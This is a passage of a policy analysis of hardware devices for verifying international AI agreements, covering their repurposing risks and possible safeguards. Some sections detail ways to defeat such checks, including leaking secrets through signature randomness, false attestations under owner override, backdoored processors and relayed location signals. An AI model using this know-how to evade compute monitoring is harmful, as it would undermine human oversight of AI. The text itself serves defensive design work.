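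These are targets, and nobody has yet validated the complete gateway in hardware. Cankaya and colleagues' Python simulation handled about 39 megabits per second, while a typical link at the edge of a data centre carries 100 gigabits per second, over 2,500 times as much. Other researchers have built devices that clean packet headers at that speed, so more engineering can probably close the gap. The separate cluster for recomputation may take longer because rivals have to agree on where it will be and who will guard it.

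Recording also allows more general checks, because the original data contains information that a guarantee processor's receipts leave out. The working draft proposes using this data to catch approved models doing forbidden things, such as running a covert influence campaign. A FLOP counter would not detect that, but the text of the requests and answers might reveal it.

Verifiers can check much less about work that stays inside the building. To check training, they would need taps between servers or between individual chips, which are harder to add. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* predicts that taps and sensors will leave significant margins of error, so they suit agreements that can tolerate some undeclared work.

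NVIDIA's progress on confidential computing could make tapped data harder to check. Vera Rubin encrypts the links between its GPUs, so nobody can check what a tap records without the key. The developer could store the keys and give them to the secure cluster later, as Cankaya and colleagues suggest for encrypted traffic at their gateway. But a developer that can choose its own keys could hide messages in them, so the two sides might have to generate the keys together.

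The verifier sees only hashes and the results of the checks, so the privacy risk comes from the developer's archive. Cankaya and colleagues assume each token travels in a packet of about 200 bytes, so their 200,000-GPU data centre would produce up to 7 petabytes of answers a day before compression. They consider the cost of storage negligible for a data centre of that size. But customers may worry about a permanent copy of everything they ask, which thieves or the developer's own government might want to read.

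A guarantee processor could avoid such an archive by checking the data as it arrives and keeping only a summary, but both sides would have to trust that processor completely, whereas the gateway relies on rivals watching each other. Which approach is easier probably depends on the states involved. Allies might prefer a device that needs little attention once installed, while rivals might trust guards and cameras more than a chip.

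Recording can't stop a developer from openly ignoring the agreement, because its accelerators work just as well without the gateway. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* suggests an intermediate arrangement for chips that support licensing. A few of the developer's own chips would issue licences to all the others, and the verifier would monitor every message to and from the issuing chips. The verifier would see each licence but couldn't refuse one, so it would learn which chips were in use without being able to shut them down.

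## How could the hardware be turned to other uses?

People can repurpose a device built to check compliance with an AI agreement. A rival government might study the device's reports to gather intelligence, or a chipmaker might use its attestations to shut out a competitor's products. People can repurpose the device with or without permission, and some of the new uses are welcome.

One welcome case comes from nuclear arms control. To prepare for a treaty banning nuclear tests, an international organisation built a worldwide network of stations that detect explosions and also earthquakes. After the Indian Ocean tsunami of December 2004 killed more than 200,000 people, the organisation began sending data to tsunami warning centres on a trial basis, and in November 2006 its member states made this a regular service. The stations needed no changes. Repurposed AI hardware might meet none of the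 conditions that held here: the states agreed to the new use openly, they knew who would receive the data, and the warning centres gained no power over anyone.

### Why generality makes repurposing easier

A new use requires hardware that can do the job, software for the job, and permission to install that software. With a narrow device, the hardware is usually the obstacle. If every accelerator had a circuit that could only count FLOP, a government that wanted to block a certain kind of research would need a different device, and replacing the old ones would take years.

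A guarantee processor that can read an accelerator's instructions and block its data already has the hardware it needs for other uses. The government would need only a new program and enough signatures to install it. By Petrie and Aarne's figures, ten programmers could write a set of basic checks in about five months. Opponents would also have much less time to object to an update than to a plan to refit the world's AI chips. The refit would be public for years before it affected anyone, but an update could take effect at the next licence renewal.

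Some narrow devices are easy to abuse too, since whoever issues a chip's licences can refuse one for any reason. But general-purpose hardware allows more precise interference. Blocking one customer's model costs less and attracts less attention than shutting down a whole data centre to stop that customer, so a government may be more tempted to do it.

### Verification data as intelligence

Even very short reports can reveal information when there are many of them. Suppose a developer's devices certify each new model on the day its training ends, and each certificate says only that training took less than 10²⁶ FLOP. If certificates arrive every 60 days for a year and then every 20 days, a rival can see that the developer is finishing models three times as often.

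An article in War on the Rocks, an American publication on defence and foreign policy, warns that verification reports could leak sensitive information. Outages could show how reliable a country's computing is. Combined with satellite images and data on power use and hiring, even a narrow report could reveal a laboratory's schedule or how quickly a state could mobilise its chips. A rival could also store the reports and analyse them years later with better tools.

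The article argues that progress in AI makes this problem harder. Better analysis helps a verifier find forbidden training runs, but also helps it draw conclusions from permitted ones, so states may become less willing to accept checks as the checks improve. The article suggests separating the compliance result from all other information and letting the inspected state confirm what the verifier collected and kept, but it calls this conjecture when the verifier is a hostile state.

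Similar fears have held up arms control before. In early 1963, the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year to verify a ban on all nuclear tests, while the United States wanted seven. Inspections could help because instruments couldn't always distinguish an underground test from an earthquake, but inspectors might also use their visits to spy. The two sides disagreed about other things too, and the treaty they signed that year left out underground tests.

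UN inspections in Iraq showed that the fear of verification being used for spying can be justified. In 1991 the Security Council created a commission, UNSCOM, to find and eliminate Iraq's chemical and biological weapons and its long-range missiles. Iraq hid much of the evidence, so the inspectors also investigated the security services that were hiding it, some of which protected Saddam Hussein. In early 1999, American newspapers reported that US intelligence had used the inspections to eavesdrop on Iraq's military, partly through equipment hidden in UNSCOM's monitoring system without the commission's knowledge. Iraq had already refused to let the inspectors back after American and British air strikes in December 1998. The UN replaced UNSCOM a year later, and its weapons inspectors did not return to Iraq until November 2002.

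A guarantee processor with a published design and very short outputs would leave less room for hidden equipment than a visiting team does. But early flexHEG devices would still need inspections, and some recording schemes would put a rival's cameras and sensors inside data centres. In Iraq, information about who was hiding weapons was useful both for disarmament and to anyone who wanted to attack the government. No device can remove this problem. In a war, a rival could use the registry of chips and data centres that Aarne and Petrie call for to choose which buildings to bomb.

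### From reporting to blocking

A device that can only report may become part of a system that blocks. NVIDIA's monitoring software has already gone from optional to compulsory for some customers, without any new hardware. In December 2025, NVIDIA described it as an optional service that customers would install to keep their chips healthy. It would track things like temperature, power use and errors, and could not change a GPU's settings. In November 2026, NVIDIA announced that the software, Fleet Intelligence, would be compulsory for some cloud providers outside the US, to confirm the chips' identity and location for government audits.

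The tool still doesn't block anything. TechSpot noted that NVIDIA could use the software to see chips in forbidden places but had no way to switch them off. According to TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*, the company has not disclosed penalties for customers who don't comply. But NVIDIA could refuse to sell them more chips. If future chips needed operating licences, as Bill Foster's planned bill would require, the same location reports could be used to decide who gets one.

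In 1999, a group of companies including IBM, Intel and Microsoft began work on "trusted computing" for personal computers. It led to a small security chip, the Trusted Platform Module (TPM), that stores keys and can provide a signed record of the software a computer has started. The companies presented the technology as protection for users, but in 2003 critics including the Cambridge security engineer Ross Anderson and the Electronic Frontier Foundation, an American digital-rights group, warned that other companies would use it against the computers' owners. For example, a service could refuse to deal with any computer that wasn't running software the service approved.

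For many years these warnings looked exaggerated, because people mainly used TPMs to encrypt their disks. In 2021, Riot Games began to require an active TPM on Windows 11 for its shooting game Valorant, to make cheating harder. Other major games have since added similar requirements. Microsoft had told manufacturers to include the chip in new Windows PCs from 2016, so most players with recent computers already had one. The TPM only supplies evidence, and the game company turns away players who don't provide it.

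Trusted computing on PCs is a close comparison for AI chips, since both rely on attestation. Experience with PCs counts against the most alarming predictions. Anderson feared that authorities would use trusted computing to delete banned documents from people's computers, which has not become normal. Many video game players also welcome measures against cheats. But a player who refuses attestation loses access to a game, while an AI company that refuses might lose access to the best chips, which have few substitutes.

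### Vendors and their customers

Chipmakers may want to control how customers use their products even when no government asks them to. For example, a manufacturer could charge more for training than for inference and use the guarantee processor to enforce the price difference. It could also block its accelerators from working with a competitor's network cards.

NVIDIA already uses contracts to restrict how customers use its products. Since 2017, the licence for its GeForce drivers, the software that runs its gaming cards, has banned most use in data centres, where the company sells more expensive chips. To enforce the ban, NVIDIA has to find out who is breaking it. A device that recognises workloads and resists tampering could detect violations automatically. Its restrictions might also be much harder to remove than NVIDIA's mining limiter.

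Customers can also be harmed by accident when other companies make a product depend on a hardware feature, as happened with copy protection. In 2015 Intel introduced SGX, a feature that isolates sensitive programs from the rest of a computer. Companies then required it for playing Ultra HD Blu-ray films on PCs. When Intel dropped SGX from its newer consumer processors in 2021, people who bought those processors could not play the discs on them with approved software. An AI company whose export permission depended on a chipmaker's attestation would face the same risk.

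The comparison holds best for existing confidential computing, where the chipmaker controls the firmware. It is weaker for a flexHEG device that needs several governments' signatures for each update. The chipmaker couldn't add a restriction to that device on its own, but it might still build restrictions into the accelerator.

### Lawful rules for other purposes

People with legitimate authority to make rules may later use those rules for other purposes. The US introduced export controls on AI chips for national security, but it now also takes a share of H200 sales to China. The Business Times' *Empty offices, ties to blacklisted firms* (2026) reports that chips assembled in Taiwan must pass through the US on their way to China so that the government can collect a 25% tariff. The Commerce Department still reviews buyers for security risks, but one company it approved listed an empty building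 as its address.

An export control lets the government demand payment when a chip is sold, while an operating licence would let it make new demands at every renewal. A 25% tariff on a $30,000 exported chip would bring in $7,500 once. With 90-day licences, the government could demand more money or a political concession about four times a year from an owner who had already paid for the chip.

Governments also attach political conditions to AI models. China's 2023 rules for generative AI services require them to uphold "core socialist values", and a US executive order of July 2025 told federal agencies to buy only language models that meet its standard of ideological neutrality. The US order covers only government purchases. But if devices could run large models only after an authority had signed them as safe, the authority could refuse to sign a model because of its politics, and the device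 would block it just as it would block a model refused for safety reasons.

Aarne and Petrie would limit agreements to real threats to international security, and suggest that states write protections against abuse into their laws or even their constitutions. Requiring several states to sign each rule change would also make it hard for one of them to use the system against another, but it wouldn't protect citizens from restrictions that all the signers want, such as a ban on using AI models in private.

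### Takeover by outsiders

Someone who steals enough update keys, or finds a flaw that many devices share, could gain the powers the designers meant for governments. Telephone networks have had this problem with the equipment that lets police tap calls under a warrant.

Vodafone's phone exchanges in Greece came from Ericsson and included a feature for legal wiretaps. Vodafone had not bought the separate software for managing these taps, so it lacked the usual way of seeing which ones were active. From mid-2004 until March 2005, unknown intruders used the feature to listen to about 100 mobile phones, including those of Prime Minister Kostas Karamanlis and several ministers. Engineers found the intrusion only after some text messages failed to arrive.

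If designers include the ability to block an accelerator but leave it switched off, an intruder might still be able to use it. Vodafone wasn't using the tapping feature either, and that made the abuse harder to notice.

American phone companies must also be able to carry out court-ordered taps, under a 1994 law. In November 2024, the FBI and the US cybersecurity agency CISA said that hackers linked to China had broken into several companies' networks. China denied involvement. The agencies said the hackers had stolen call records, intercepted some people's private communications and copied information about court-ordered surveillance. A foreign intelligence service could use that information to learn which of its agents the US was watching. The breaches show that tapping systems hold information worth stealing, but they don't prove that the systems made the networks less secure, because the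 hackers stole far more than surveillance records.

A phone network is a large, complicated system with many administrators, while a guarantee processor should be smaller and open to public scrutiny. Requiring several signatures would also help. But if all devices used the same design, one flaw could expose every data centre that relied on them.

The flaw might even be deliberate, and people other than those who planted it could exploit it. Aarne and Petrie mention speculation that the US National Security Agency weakened two encryption standards, including Dual_EC_DRBG, a method for generating random numbers. In 2015 the network equipment maker Juniper disclosed that someone had secretly altered its firewall software. Outside researchers concluded that the intruder had changed Juniper's version of Dual_EC to be able to exploit its weakness.

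In Aarne and Petrie's most worrying scenario, a state frees a very large number of its own devices from an enforced ruleset, then vetoes any change that would free other states' devices. They say the mere possibility of this might make an agreement with enforced rules unacceptable to major states. If the devices only verified, the other states could abandon the agreement as soon as they detected the cheating, but under enforced rules they would first have to find a way to free their own chips.

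### The dispute over location checks

Governments and companies are already arguing about these risks. In May 2025, members of the US Congress introduced the Chip Security Act, which aims to stop people from smuggling AI chips to China. On 31 July, China's internet regulator summoned NVIDIA to explain alleged backdoors in its H20 chip, but published no evidence of them. It cited American lawmakers' calls for tracking and claimed that American experts had said NVIDIA's technology for locating chips and shutting them down remotely was mature.

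NVIDIA denied that its chips had backdoors or kill switches. Its chief security officer, David Reber, argued in an August post that chips should never contain them, because a control built into hardware is a permanent flaw that hackers will try to exploit. He cited the Clipper chip, an American encryption chip of the 1990s that gave the government a way to read users' messages. A researcher found a weakness in it, and the government eventually gave up the plan. Reber accepted optional software, such as a service for finding a lost phone, because the user controls it.

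Supporters of location checks respond that the checks are not a kill switch, because timing a chip's reply gives nobody the power to disable it. Some supporters, including GeoComply, Multibeam and Fortaegis, also argued in a letter that more reliable verification would speed up export approvals and raise sales, according to Sputnik (2026), a Russian state outlet relaying a report by NBC. The three companies develop location technology and acknowledged that they would benefit.

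The two sides also disagree about whether the checks would work. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which NVIDIA belongs, called the Act's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But according to Foster, NVIDIA's representatives told him privately that the company could do the tracking (Newsroom America, *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts*, 2026). They put nothing in writing, and NVIDIA did not respond to questions about his account.

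NVIDIA's principle seems sound for kill switches, but it applies less clearly to location checks, which can run in software without affecting the chip's operation. The company has also weakened its own distinction, because some customers can no longer choose whether to use Fleet Intelligence, though it is still software that cannot disable a chip.

The supporters' reply may not reassure China, which can't fully inspect NVIDIA's proprietary chips and so has to trust NVIDIA's claim that a location check does nothing else. China may also have had a commercial motive for the summons, because doubts about NVIDIA help Chinese chipmakers. Either way, an American proposal alone damaged trust in the chips before any law required a check.

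The Act is now close to becoming law. The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026) reported in November that the Senate had included it in its version of the annual defence bill. Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia* reported that on 3 December Senator Tim Scott gave the last approval congressional leaders needed to put the Act in the final bill. Both houses still had to pass the bill, as they have every year for the last half century.

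The Chip Security Act may not lead to tracking signals. The text that the House committee approved in March, quoted in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), gives the Commerce Department up to a year to require a "chip security mechanism", which may be software, firmware, hardware or a physical measure such as periodic audits at the buyer's site. Rehman objects that "periodic" audits need not be unannounced, so smugglers might have time to move chips beforehand. Eastland reports that the three chip bills in the package changed little in the final negotiations.

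The Act therefore leaves important choices to officials. They could satisfy it by counting chips in a warehouse or by requiring every exported chip to respond to a server. The second option would create a system that later governments could use for other purposes.

### Does verification alone give states new power?

Petrie and colleagues argue that a device without enforcement would give states no coercive power they did not already have, because a determined state can already carry out comprehensive surveillance. Aarne and Petrie add that the owner of a verifying device always knows what it is proving and can refuse an illegal demand. They would put enforcement only on specialised AI chips, never on personal phones or computers. They also expect governments to impose some oversight if AI proves as dangerous as nuclear weapons, and the hardware could make that oversight more private.

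This argument is largely right about direct force within a country. A government that wants to stop a data centre can send the police or cut off the electricity, and verification hardware would not add much to that. Enforcement hardware would add most abroad, where an exporting state could use it to stop chips that its police can't reach. Without it, that state would have to rely on measures such as refusing to sell more chips.

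The claim about surveillance is weaker because it ignores cost. In a 2012 US Supreme Court case about a GPS tracker on a suspect's car, Justice Samuel Alito wrote that before computers, the greatest protections of privacy were practical. Police rarely followed a car for four weeks because it would have taken a large team, but the tracker made this kind of surveillance cheap.

Verification hardware could do the same for inspections. Suppose a regulator has $10 million a year to supervise 5,000 companies. If an audit costs $100,000, the regulator can audit 100 companies a year, or 2%. If collecting and checking a signed report costs $1, it can ask every company for a report five times a day. The companies then have far less privacy in practice, even though the regulator's legal powers haven't changed.

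Reports that are easier to produce could also replace more intrusive audits. A company might prefer giving a hundred short answers to one visit from inspectors who read its code, as long as the government keeps asking only for short answers. But once reliable records exist, a government can demand a more detailed report, and the company can no longer truthfully say that it cannot produce one.

The right to refuse to prove compliance loses value as proof becomes easier. Suppose that 10 of 1,000 chip owners have broken a rule and always refuse. If proof is expensive and reveals secrets, perhaps half of the 990 honest owners refuse too, so only 10 of the 505 owners who refuse, or about 2%, are guilty. If proof becomes cheap and private, perhaps only 10 honest owners still refuse. Half of those who refuse are now guilty, and a regulator might reasonably investigate all of them. An honest owner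 who objects on principle then becomes a suspect, even though its legal right to refuse has not changed.

The other weakness in the argument is that enforcement could be added later. In Petrie and colleagues' design, enforcement is an optional firmware setting, so an update could turn a verifying device with an interlock into an enforcement device. An owner could refuse the update, but a government could make accepting it a condition of buying more chips or operating a data centre.

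Petrie and colleagues' own plan for adoption follows a similar path. Companies would first build verifiable chips to protect their models, and governments could later require the technology for certain data centres abroad. If rival states needed to regulate AI together, they could then extend the same systems to many more data centres. Each step might be justified, and the plan keeps enforcement optional. But by the last step the hardware would be widespread, and governments would have had years of practice in requiring it.

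A verifying device that cannot stop the accelerator would be much harder to convert. A government could still punish owners for what the device reported, but it would have to replace or refit the chips to make them block workloads.

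## What would make a general device safe to accept?

A chip's owner fears that a verification device will spy on it or shut it down, while the verifier fears false reports. Dalrymple wants the device to rule out secret surveillance and secret shutdowns but still let governments block forbidden work.

Designers can choose from several safeguards, but most either protect one side while somewhat disadvantaging the other or make the device less general.

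### A device that cannot stop the chip

The surest protection against a remote shutdown is to leave out any circuit that could perform one. In the flexHEG design, an update could switch on enforcement. A stricter design would only copy data from the accelerator's cables and measure its power use, with no connection to its power supply or reset line.

Such a device also couldn't hold any keys that the accelerator needs. Guarantee processors that encrypt the traffic between accelerators can halt a training run by stopping that encryption. The designers would have to leave encryption to other hardware, whose maker could then halt training. The enclosure could respond to tampering by erasing the device's own signing key, but it would have to leave the accelerator working.

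This protects the owner from whoever controls the device's updates, but not from the chipmaker, which could hide a kill switch in the accelerator itself. China's suspicions about the H20 would therefore remain.

A developer could still use the device to prove that it had stayed within a training limit, done no AI work or kept its chips in an allowed country. Private tests of a model could run on a few separate machines with full protection. But the device couldn't support binding commitments or controlled deployment, because both require it to withhold something from the owner.

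The verifier would have to respond to violations after they happened. Aarne and Petrie argue that an agreement could still hold if states detect cheating quickly, because the cheater would gain only a small lead. In their simple model, an agreement is likely to hold if states believe that catastrophe is at least 10% likely without it, cheating first gives at most a 75% chance of winning the AI race, and winning is worth only moderately more to them than the existing balance of power.

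A rough calculation shows why speed matters. Suppose the agreement is worth 1 to a state, winning the race is worth 1.5, and losing or a catastrophe is worth 0. If c is the chance of catastrophe, cheating is worth

(1 − c) × 0.75 × 1.5

This is less than 1 if c is above about 11%. If slow detection raised the chance of winning to 90%, cheating would be worthwhile unless c was above about 26%. These values are guesses, and the calculation assumes that the agreement removes all risk of catastrophe. Aarne and Petrie also make an exception for a violation that could do irreversible damage before anyone responded, perhaps within hours, but they don't consider this particularly plausible at present.

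### Controlling what leaves the device

The owner controls the cables, so it can read each report before sending it and block anything that doesn't fit an agreed format. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* applies this rule to a whole building, so that only information the parties agreed on in advance gets out and confidential data stays inside even in encrypted form. Amodo would likewise have the parties agree on a narrow set of claims and withhold everything else, including weights, customers' data and test questions.

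Reading the reports would not reveal every leak, because a device can hide information in a signature. In *Trusted Computing*, a paper for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, Schoen (2003) warned that security hardware has access to important secrets and could leak them through its own certificates. Many signature methods use a random number of about 32 bytes, which a device with a backdoor could replace with part of a secret, encrypted to look random.

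If each of the 20,000 chips in the opening example sent out one signed receipt per second, the receipts could leak 640 kilobytes per second, enough to steal the largest Llama 3 model in about 15 days. If the receipts stayed in the building and only one signed summary left each month, the summary could leak 32 bytes. Limiting how often the devices send messages therefore protects the owner more than reading every message does.

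In exchange, the verifier gives up automatic alarms. If a device detects tampering, it can't send an alert outside without the owner's cooperation, so the verifier has to set deadlines for reports and treat a missed deadline as a warning.

This safeguard is also harder to apply to controlled deployment. When a device encrypts a model for another country's devices, the owner can't read the outgoing file to check whether the device has added anything. The owner has to either trust the device or forbid the transfer.

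### Owner override

The owner can also refuse to send a report, but Schoen argued that this choice offers little protection when a service can turn away anyone who refuses. He called it "economically unreasonable" to assume that people will benefit from a technology just because they can decline to use it.

His solution, "owner override", would let an owner who was physically at the computer order it to sign a false description of its software. A virus couldn't give that order, so attestation would still reveal changes made without the owner's knowledge. But if a bank demanded a particular browser, the owner could use another and have the computer attest to the one the bank wanted. The Freedom to Tinker blog post *Fixing Trusted Computing* (2003) agreed that this would remove most of the harm and keep most of the security benefits.

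Schoen acknowledged that owner override would stop people from trusting a remote computer if they distrusted its owner. For example, an online game couldn't use attestation to keep out cheats. He thought this was acceptable on personal computers, but verification between rivals depends on being able to trust a computer without trusting its owner.

The developer in the opening example broke the agreement by starting its second training run from the first run's model. With owner override, it could make its devices sign a statement that the second run had started from random weights. An honest developer would send the same statement, so the verifier would learn nothing from it. If the verifier thought there was a 10% chance of cheating before it received the statement, it should still think so afterwards.

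Suppose instead that the devices can't lie, but a cheat has a 5% chance of forging a statement. After a clean report, the chance that the developer is cheating falls to

(0.1 × 0.05) / (0.1 × 0.05 + 0.9)

or about 0.6%. Owner override would also ruin private tests, because an evaluator might send its secret questions to a device that only claimed to protect them.

In *EFF Comments on LT Policy on Owner/User Choice and Control 0.8* (2003), Schoen told Intel that people could abuse its planned security technology even if it were opt-in, because they could pressure owners into opting in. He said Intel's policy of good practices couldn't prevent this. His point still applies to AI chips.

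A better response for AI chips would be to limit the questions the device can answer. If it can sign only the answers listed in an agreement, the owner still can't lie, but a government can't pressure the owner into producing a more detailed signed answer. The parties would have to update the device to ask anything new, which would make it slower to adapt but give owners a chance to object.

### Checking chips against a public design

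All these safeguards depend on the device doing what its designers claim. Publishing the design lets each side look for hidden functions, but the factory might build something else. Aarne and Petrie would therefore take a random sample of finished devices, perhaps one in 1,000. Inspectors would test how the devices behave, check that the tamper response works, and compare detailed images of the chips with the design.

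If an attacker gets 1,000 bad devices into production, inspectors who sample one in every 1,000 devices have about a 63% chance of picking at least one of them (1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰). Aarne and Petrie's footnote mislabels this formula as the chance of picking none, but their conclusion is right. Because detailed imaging is expensive, they suggest imaging only some of the sampled devices. If inspectors imaged one in ten of the sampled devices, the chance of imaging a bad one would fall to about 10%, and they would still have to recognise the backdoor.

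Aarne and Petrie would also assign devices to customers at random, so that an attacker couldn't direct a bad batch to a particular data centre. Suppose 1,000 out of a million devices are bad. A developer that buys 20,000 would get about 20 bad ones. At about 10¹⁵ FLOP per second each, roughly the speed of an H100, 20 chips could perform about 1.7 × 10²³ FLOP in 100 days, a little over half of what OpenAI used to train GPT-3. That would contribute very little towards breaking a limit of 10²⁶ FLOP, but a single bad device might be enough to steal a model. Sampling therefore protects a training limit much better than it protects secrets.

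The cost of destroying some devices to inspect them seems acceptable. If inspectors destroyed one in every 1,000 devices, each worth $30,000, this would add about $30 to the cost of each remaining device. Aarne and Petrie would spend more on other checks, such as having someone other than the manufacturer test every guarantee processor and rewarding intelligence agencies that manage to compromise the production process.

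Open auditing takes away little that owners or verifiers need, but it makes proprietary processors harder to use. The parties would also have to repeat much of the review whenever the hardware changed. Sampling checks only the hardware, so the parties would have to examine software updates separately.

### Using programmable logic

Petrie and Aarne suggest running some or all of the checks on a field-programmable gate array (FPGA). An FPGA leaves the factory as a grid of similar blocks, and a configuration file later sets what the blocks do and how they connect. Auditors can read the configuration, and the regular grid may make physical changes easier to spot.

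An FPGA also makes a factory backdoor harder to plan. The designers can write many configurations that do the same job with different layouts, and each device can use a different one. Suppose the code that checks signatures occupies 1% of the grid, and an attacker hides a malicious circuit in one block. If the layout is random, the circuit has a 1% chance of being where the signatures are checked, so about ten out of 1,000 tampered devices would work as the attacker intended. Kütt and Glaser make a similar argument for old processors, whose makers couldn't have known that anyone would use them for inspections.

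But an FPGA has fixed parts, such as the circuit that loads the configuration, and a backdoor there could affect every layout. FPGAs are also slower and less efficient than circuits designed for one task, so designers might use an FPGA to count operations and sign reports, and use ordinary circuits to encrypt fast connections. The verifier would then have to trust those circuits or find another way to check them.

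### Processors from rival makers

If two rival blocs can't agree on one guarantee processor, each could make its own. Aarne and Petrie describe a design where both processors follow the same specification and everything passes through both. If their outputs differ, the device locks down.

Suppose the first bloc's processor has a backdoor that lets a forbidden training run through. The second processor still blocks the run, so one dishonest maker can't permit forbidden work alone. But either maker could build a processor that halts the chip by refusing permitted work on a secret signal.

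With three processors and a majority vote, one dishonest maker can do neither:

| Arrangement | Can one maker permit forbidden work? | Can one maker halt the chip? | Can two makers together do either? |
|---|---|---|---|
| One processor | Yes | Yes | Does not apply |
| Two processors that must both approve | No | Yes | Yes |
| Three processors with a majority vote | No | No | Yes |

Suppose each maker has an independent 2% chance of having hidden a backdoor that can permit forbidden work, and the same chance of having hidden one that can halt the chip. With two processors, the chance of false approval is 0.04%, but the chance that someone can halt the chip is about 4%. With three, each chance is about 0.12%. A 1% chance that two of the three makers are working together would be a much larger risk.

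The third processor therefore helps only if its maker is independent of both blocs. If two makers belong to the same bloc, that bloc controls every vote, and the other bloc would be safer with two processors and a veto. Petrie and Aarne acknowledge that using several makers may increase the risk of sabotage by a single bad processor.

A majority vote also needs a circuit to count the votes, and whoever controls that circuit controls the result. Two processors can avoid this if the data passes through one and then the other, since each can block it directly. In both cases, all sides must trust the enclosure around the processors. Aarne and Petrie suggest nesting several enclosures, each made by a different bloc. They think raising security from 5% to 10% of the system's cost would be tolerable.

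The processors must reach exactly the same answer, so they need the same random numbers when they choose which results to recheck. A dishonest maker that supplied those numbers could steer the checks away from a violation. To prevent this, the processors could generate the numbers jointly, as the two sides do in Cankaya and colleagues' gateway.

Rival processors would work better in a device that only verifies. Each could sign its own report, and each bloc could rely on the processor it had made. A dishonest maker could withhold a signature or make a false accusation. Inspectors would then have to find out which processor was wrong, but the accelerator would keep working in the meantime.

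Aarne and Petrie also suggest that each bloc could make the enclosures for the other's chips. Each would then have a strong reason to make its enclosures hard to open. They would not have the blocs make each other's guarantee processors, because a hidden flaw could let the maker restrict its rival's chips.

### Tamper responses without a remote trigger

A device that destroys its accelerator when someone tampers with it could also destroy it on command. If the guarantee processor could trigger this response, someone who forged one update might destroy every accelerator whose device installed it. Petrie and colleagues propose keeping the processor separate from the tamper response, which removes that danger.

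The owner still has to trust the enclosure's maker not to add a hidden trigger. The owner also has to protect the conditions that the sensors measure from tampering. If the sensors react to heat, for example, an intruder who hacked the building's cooling system might be able to set them off.

Separating the tamper response means governments can no longer destroy stolen chips from a distance. They could still let the chips' operating licences expire, and could reverse a mistake by issuing a new licence. The separation therefore protects owners from permanent damage, but not from shutdown if their devices need licences.

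Early devices might not have this safeguard. Petrie and colleagues imagine a makeshift version in which the system disables itself by erasing the code it needs to start. An attacker who took over the software might be able to trigger the erasure unless the designers keep the erasing circuit separate.

### Location checks that do not identify the chip

In an ordinary location check, the chip signs a number from a landmark, so the landmark learns which chip is nearby. Petrie and colleagues point out that if the device measures the delay itself, it can send the landmark an anonymous request. The devices could also combine their results into one statement that all 20,000 chips are in the right country.

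This makes it harder for the landmark's operator to map every data centre, but the operator may still see the network address that sent the request. The owner could hide it by routing the request through another server, but the added delay would make the result less precise. The verifier would also find it harder to trace a particular missing chip.

Anonymity also gives some protection if the device restricts itself when no landmark replies. An operator that can't identify a chip can't single it out by ignoring its requests. But Petrie and colleagues note that the operator could refuse all anonymous requests. They suggest that devices accept replies from landmarks run by several states, so that no single operator could stop them. This would make forgery easier, because a state could secretly put one of its landmarks in a forbidden country and vouch for smuggled chips there.

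Dalrymple would use signals from satellites, which a device could receive without sending anything out. But the owner controls the antenna and could receive the signals at an approved site, then forward them to a chip elsewhere. Sending them 1,000 km through optical fibre would delay them by about 5 milliseconds. A clock that drifts by one part in a million could be wrong by that much after 83 minutes, so the device would need a much better clock or an occasional two-way check to detect the delay.

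### Political and legal limits

Technical safeguards can't determine which rules governments should make, so Aarne and Petrie also propose political and legal limits in their section "Mitigating Abuse of Power". The strongest is probably to put enforcement only on specialised AI chips. A government that wanted to control personal computers would then have to replace them, which would be slow and obvious. But many people use AI through data centres, so enforcement there could still affect what they can do on their own computers.

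The legal protections are weaker. Aarne and Petrie would restrict agreements to genuine threats to international security, but the governments that sign an agreement would also decide what counts as such a threat. A law protects owners only if courts can enforce it against the government.

Letting any one of several major states renew a device's licence would protect well against abuse, but it would make licences almost useless against those states, because each could keep licensing its own developers after they had broken the agreement. A baseline ruleset would protect owners more directly, but only for the work it covers.

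Aarne and Petrie expect governments to impose some oversight anyway. If they are right, that is a good reason to prefer hardware that reveals little over inspectors who see everything, but it doesn't justify building enforcement into the hardware. The hardware might also stay in use long after the fear that justified it has passed.

### What Chinese and American experts accept

An owner and a verifier can accept a safeguard only if they believe it works, and research by one side may not convince the other. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), published by the Safe AI Forum in November, examines how governments could turn general goals into claims that someone can check. The report, whose writers include experts from both countries, discusses three complementary approaches, based on oversight, proofs and infrastructure, and ways for both countries to do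 research that each can trust.

The report does not claim to have found an arrangement that both governments would accept. It concludes that finding one will require more research and testing, and the involvement of public authorities and industry. The report shows that experts from both countries can work together on verification, but it is not an endorsement of flexHEG by either government.

Dong is more confident about the technology in *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, an article published by a centre at Tsinghua University in Beijing. Dong supports cryptographic proofs that reveal nothing about a model's weights or data, as well as records that show tampering, and would start building these tools before demanding political trust. Such proofs are still far too slow for large workloads, so for now states would probably have to rely on hardware. They would still need to agree on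 who makes and inspects it.

Any agreement on hardware would also have to settle which uses to give up:

| Safeguard | Main misuse it prevents | Flexibility it removes |
|---|---|---|
| No circuit that can stop the accelerator | Remote shutdown through the device | Enforced limits, binding commitments and controlled deployment |
| Owner control over outgoing data | Secret surveillance | Automatic alarms and encrypted transfers that the owner can't read |
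| Fixed list of permitted answers | Pressure to reveal more | Quick answers to new questions |
| Owner override | Pressure to use approved software | Verification between rivals |
| Open design with random sampling | Hidden functions in the hardware | Easy use of proprietary parts and quick hardware changes |
| Programmable logic | Backdoors aimed at a known circuit | Some high-speed checks and encryption |
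| Two rival processors that must agree | False approval by one maker | Continued work when either processor refuses |
| Three processors with a majority vote | False approval or a veto by one maker | Use by two blocs without an independent third maker |
| Separate tamper response | Mass destruction by remote command | Remote destruction of stolen chips |
| Anonymous location checks | Tracking of individual chips | Easy tracing of a missing chip |
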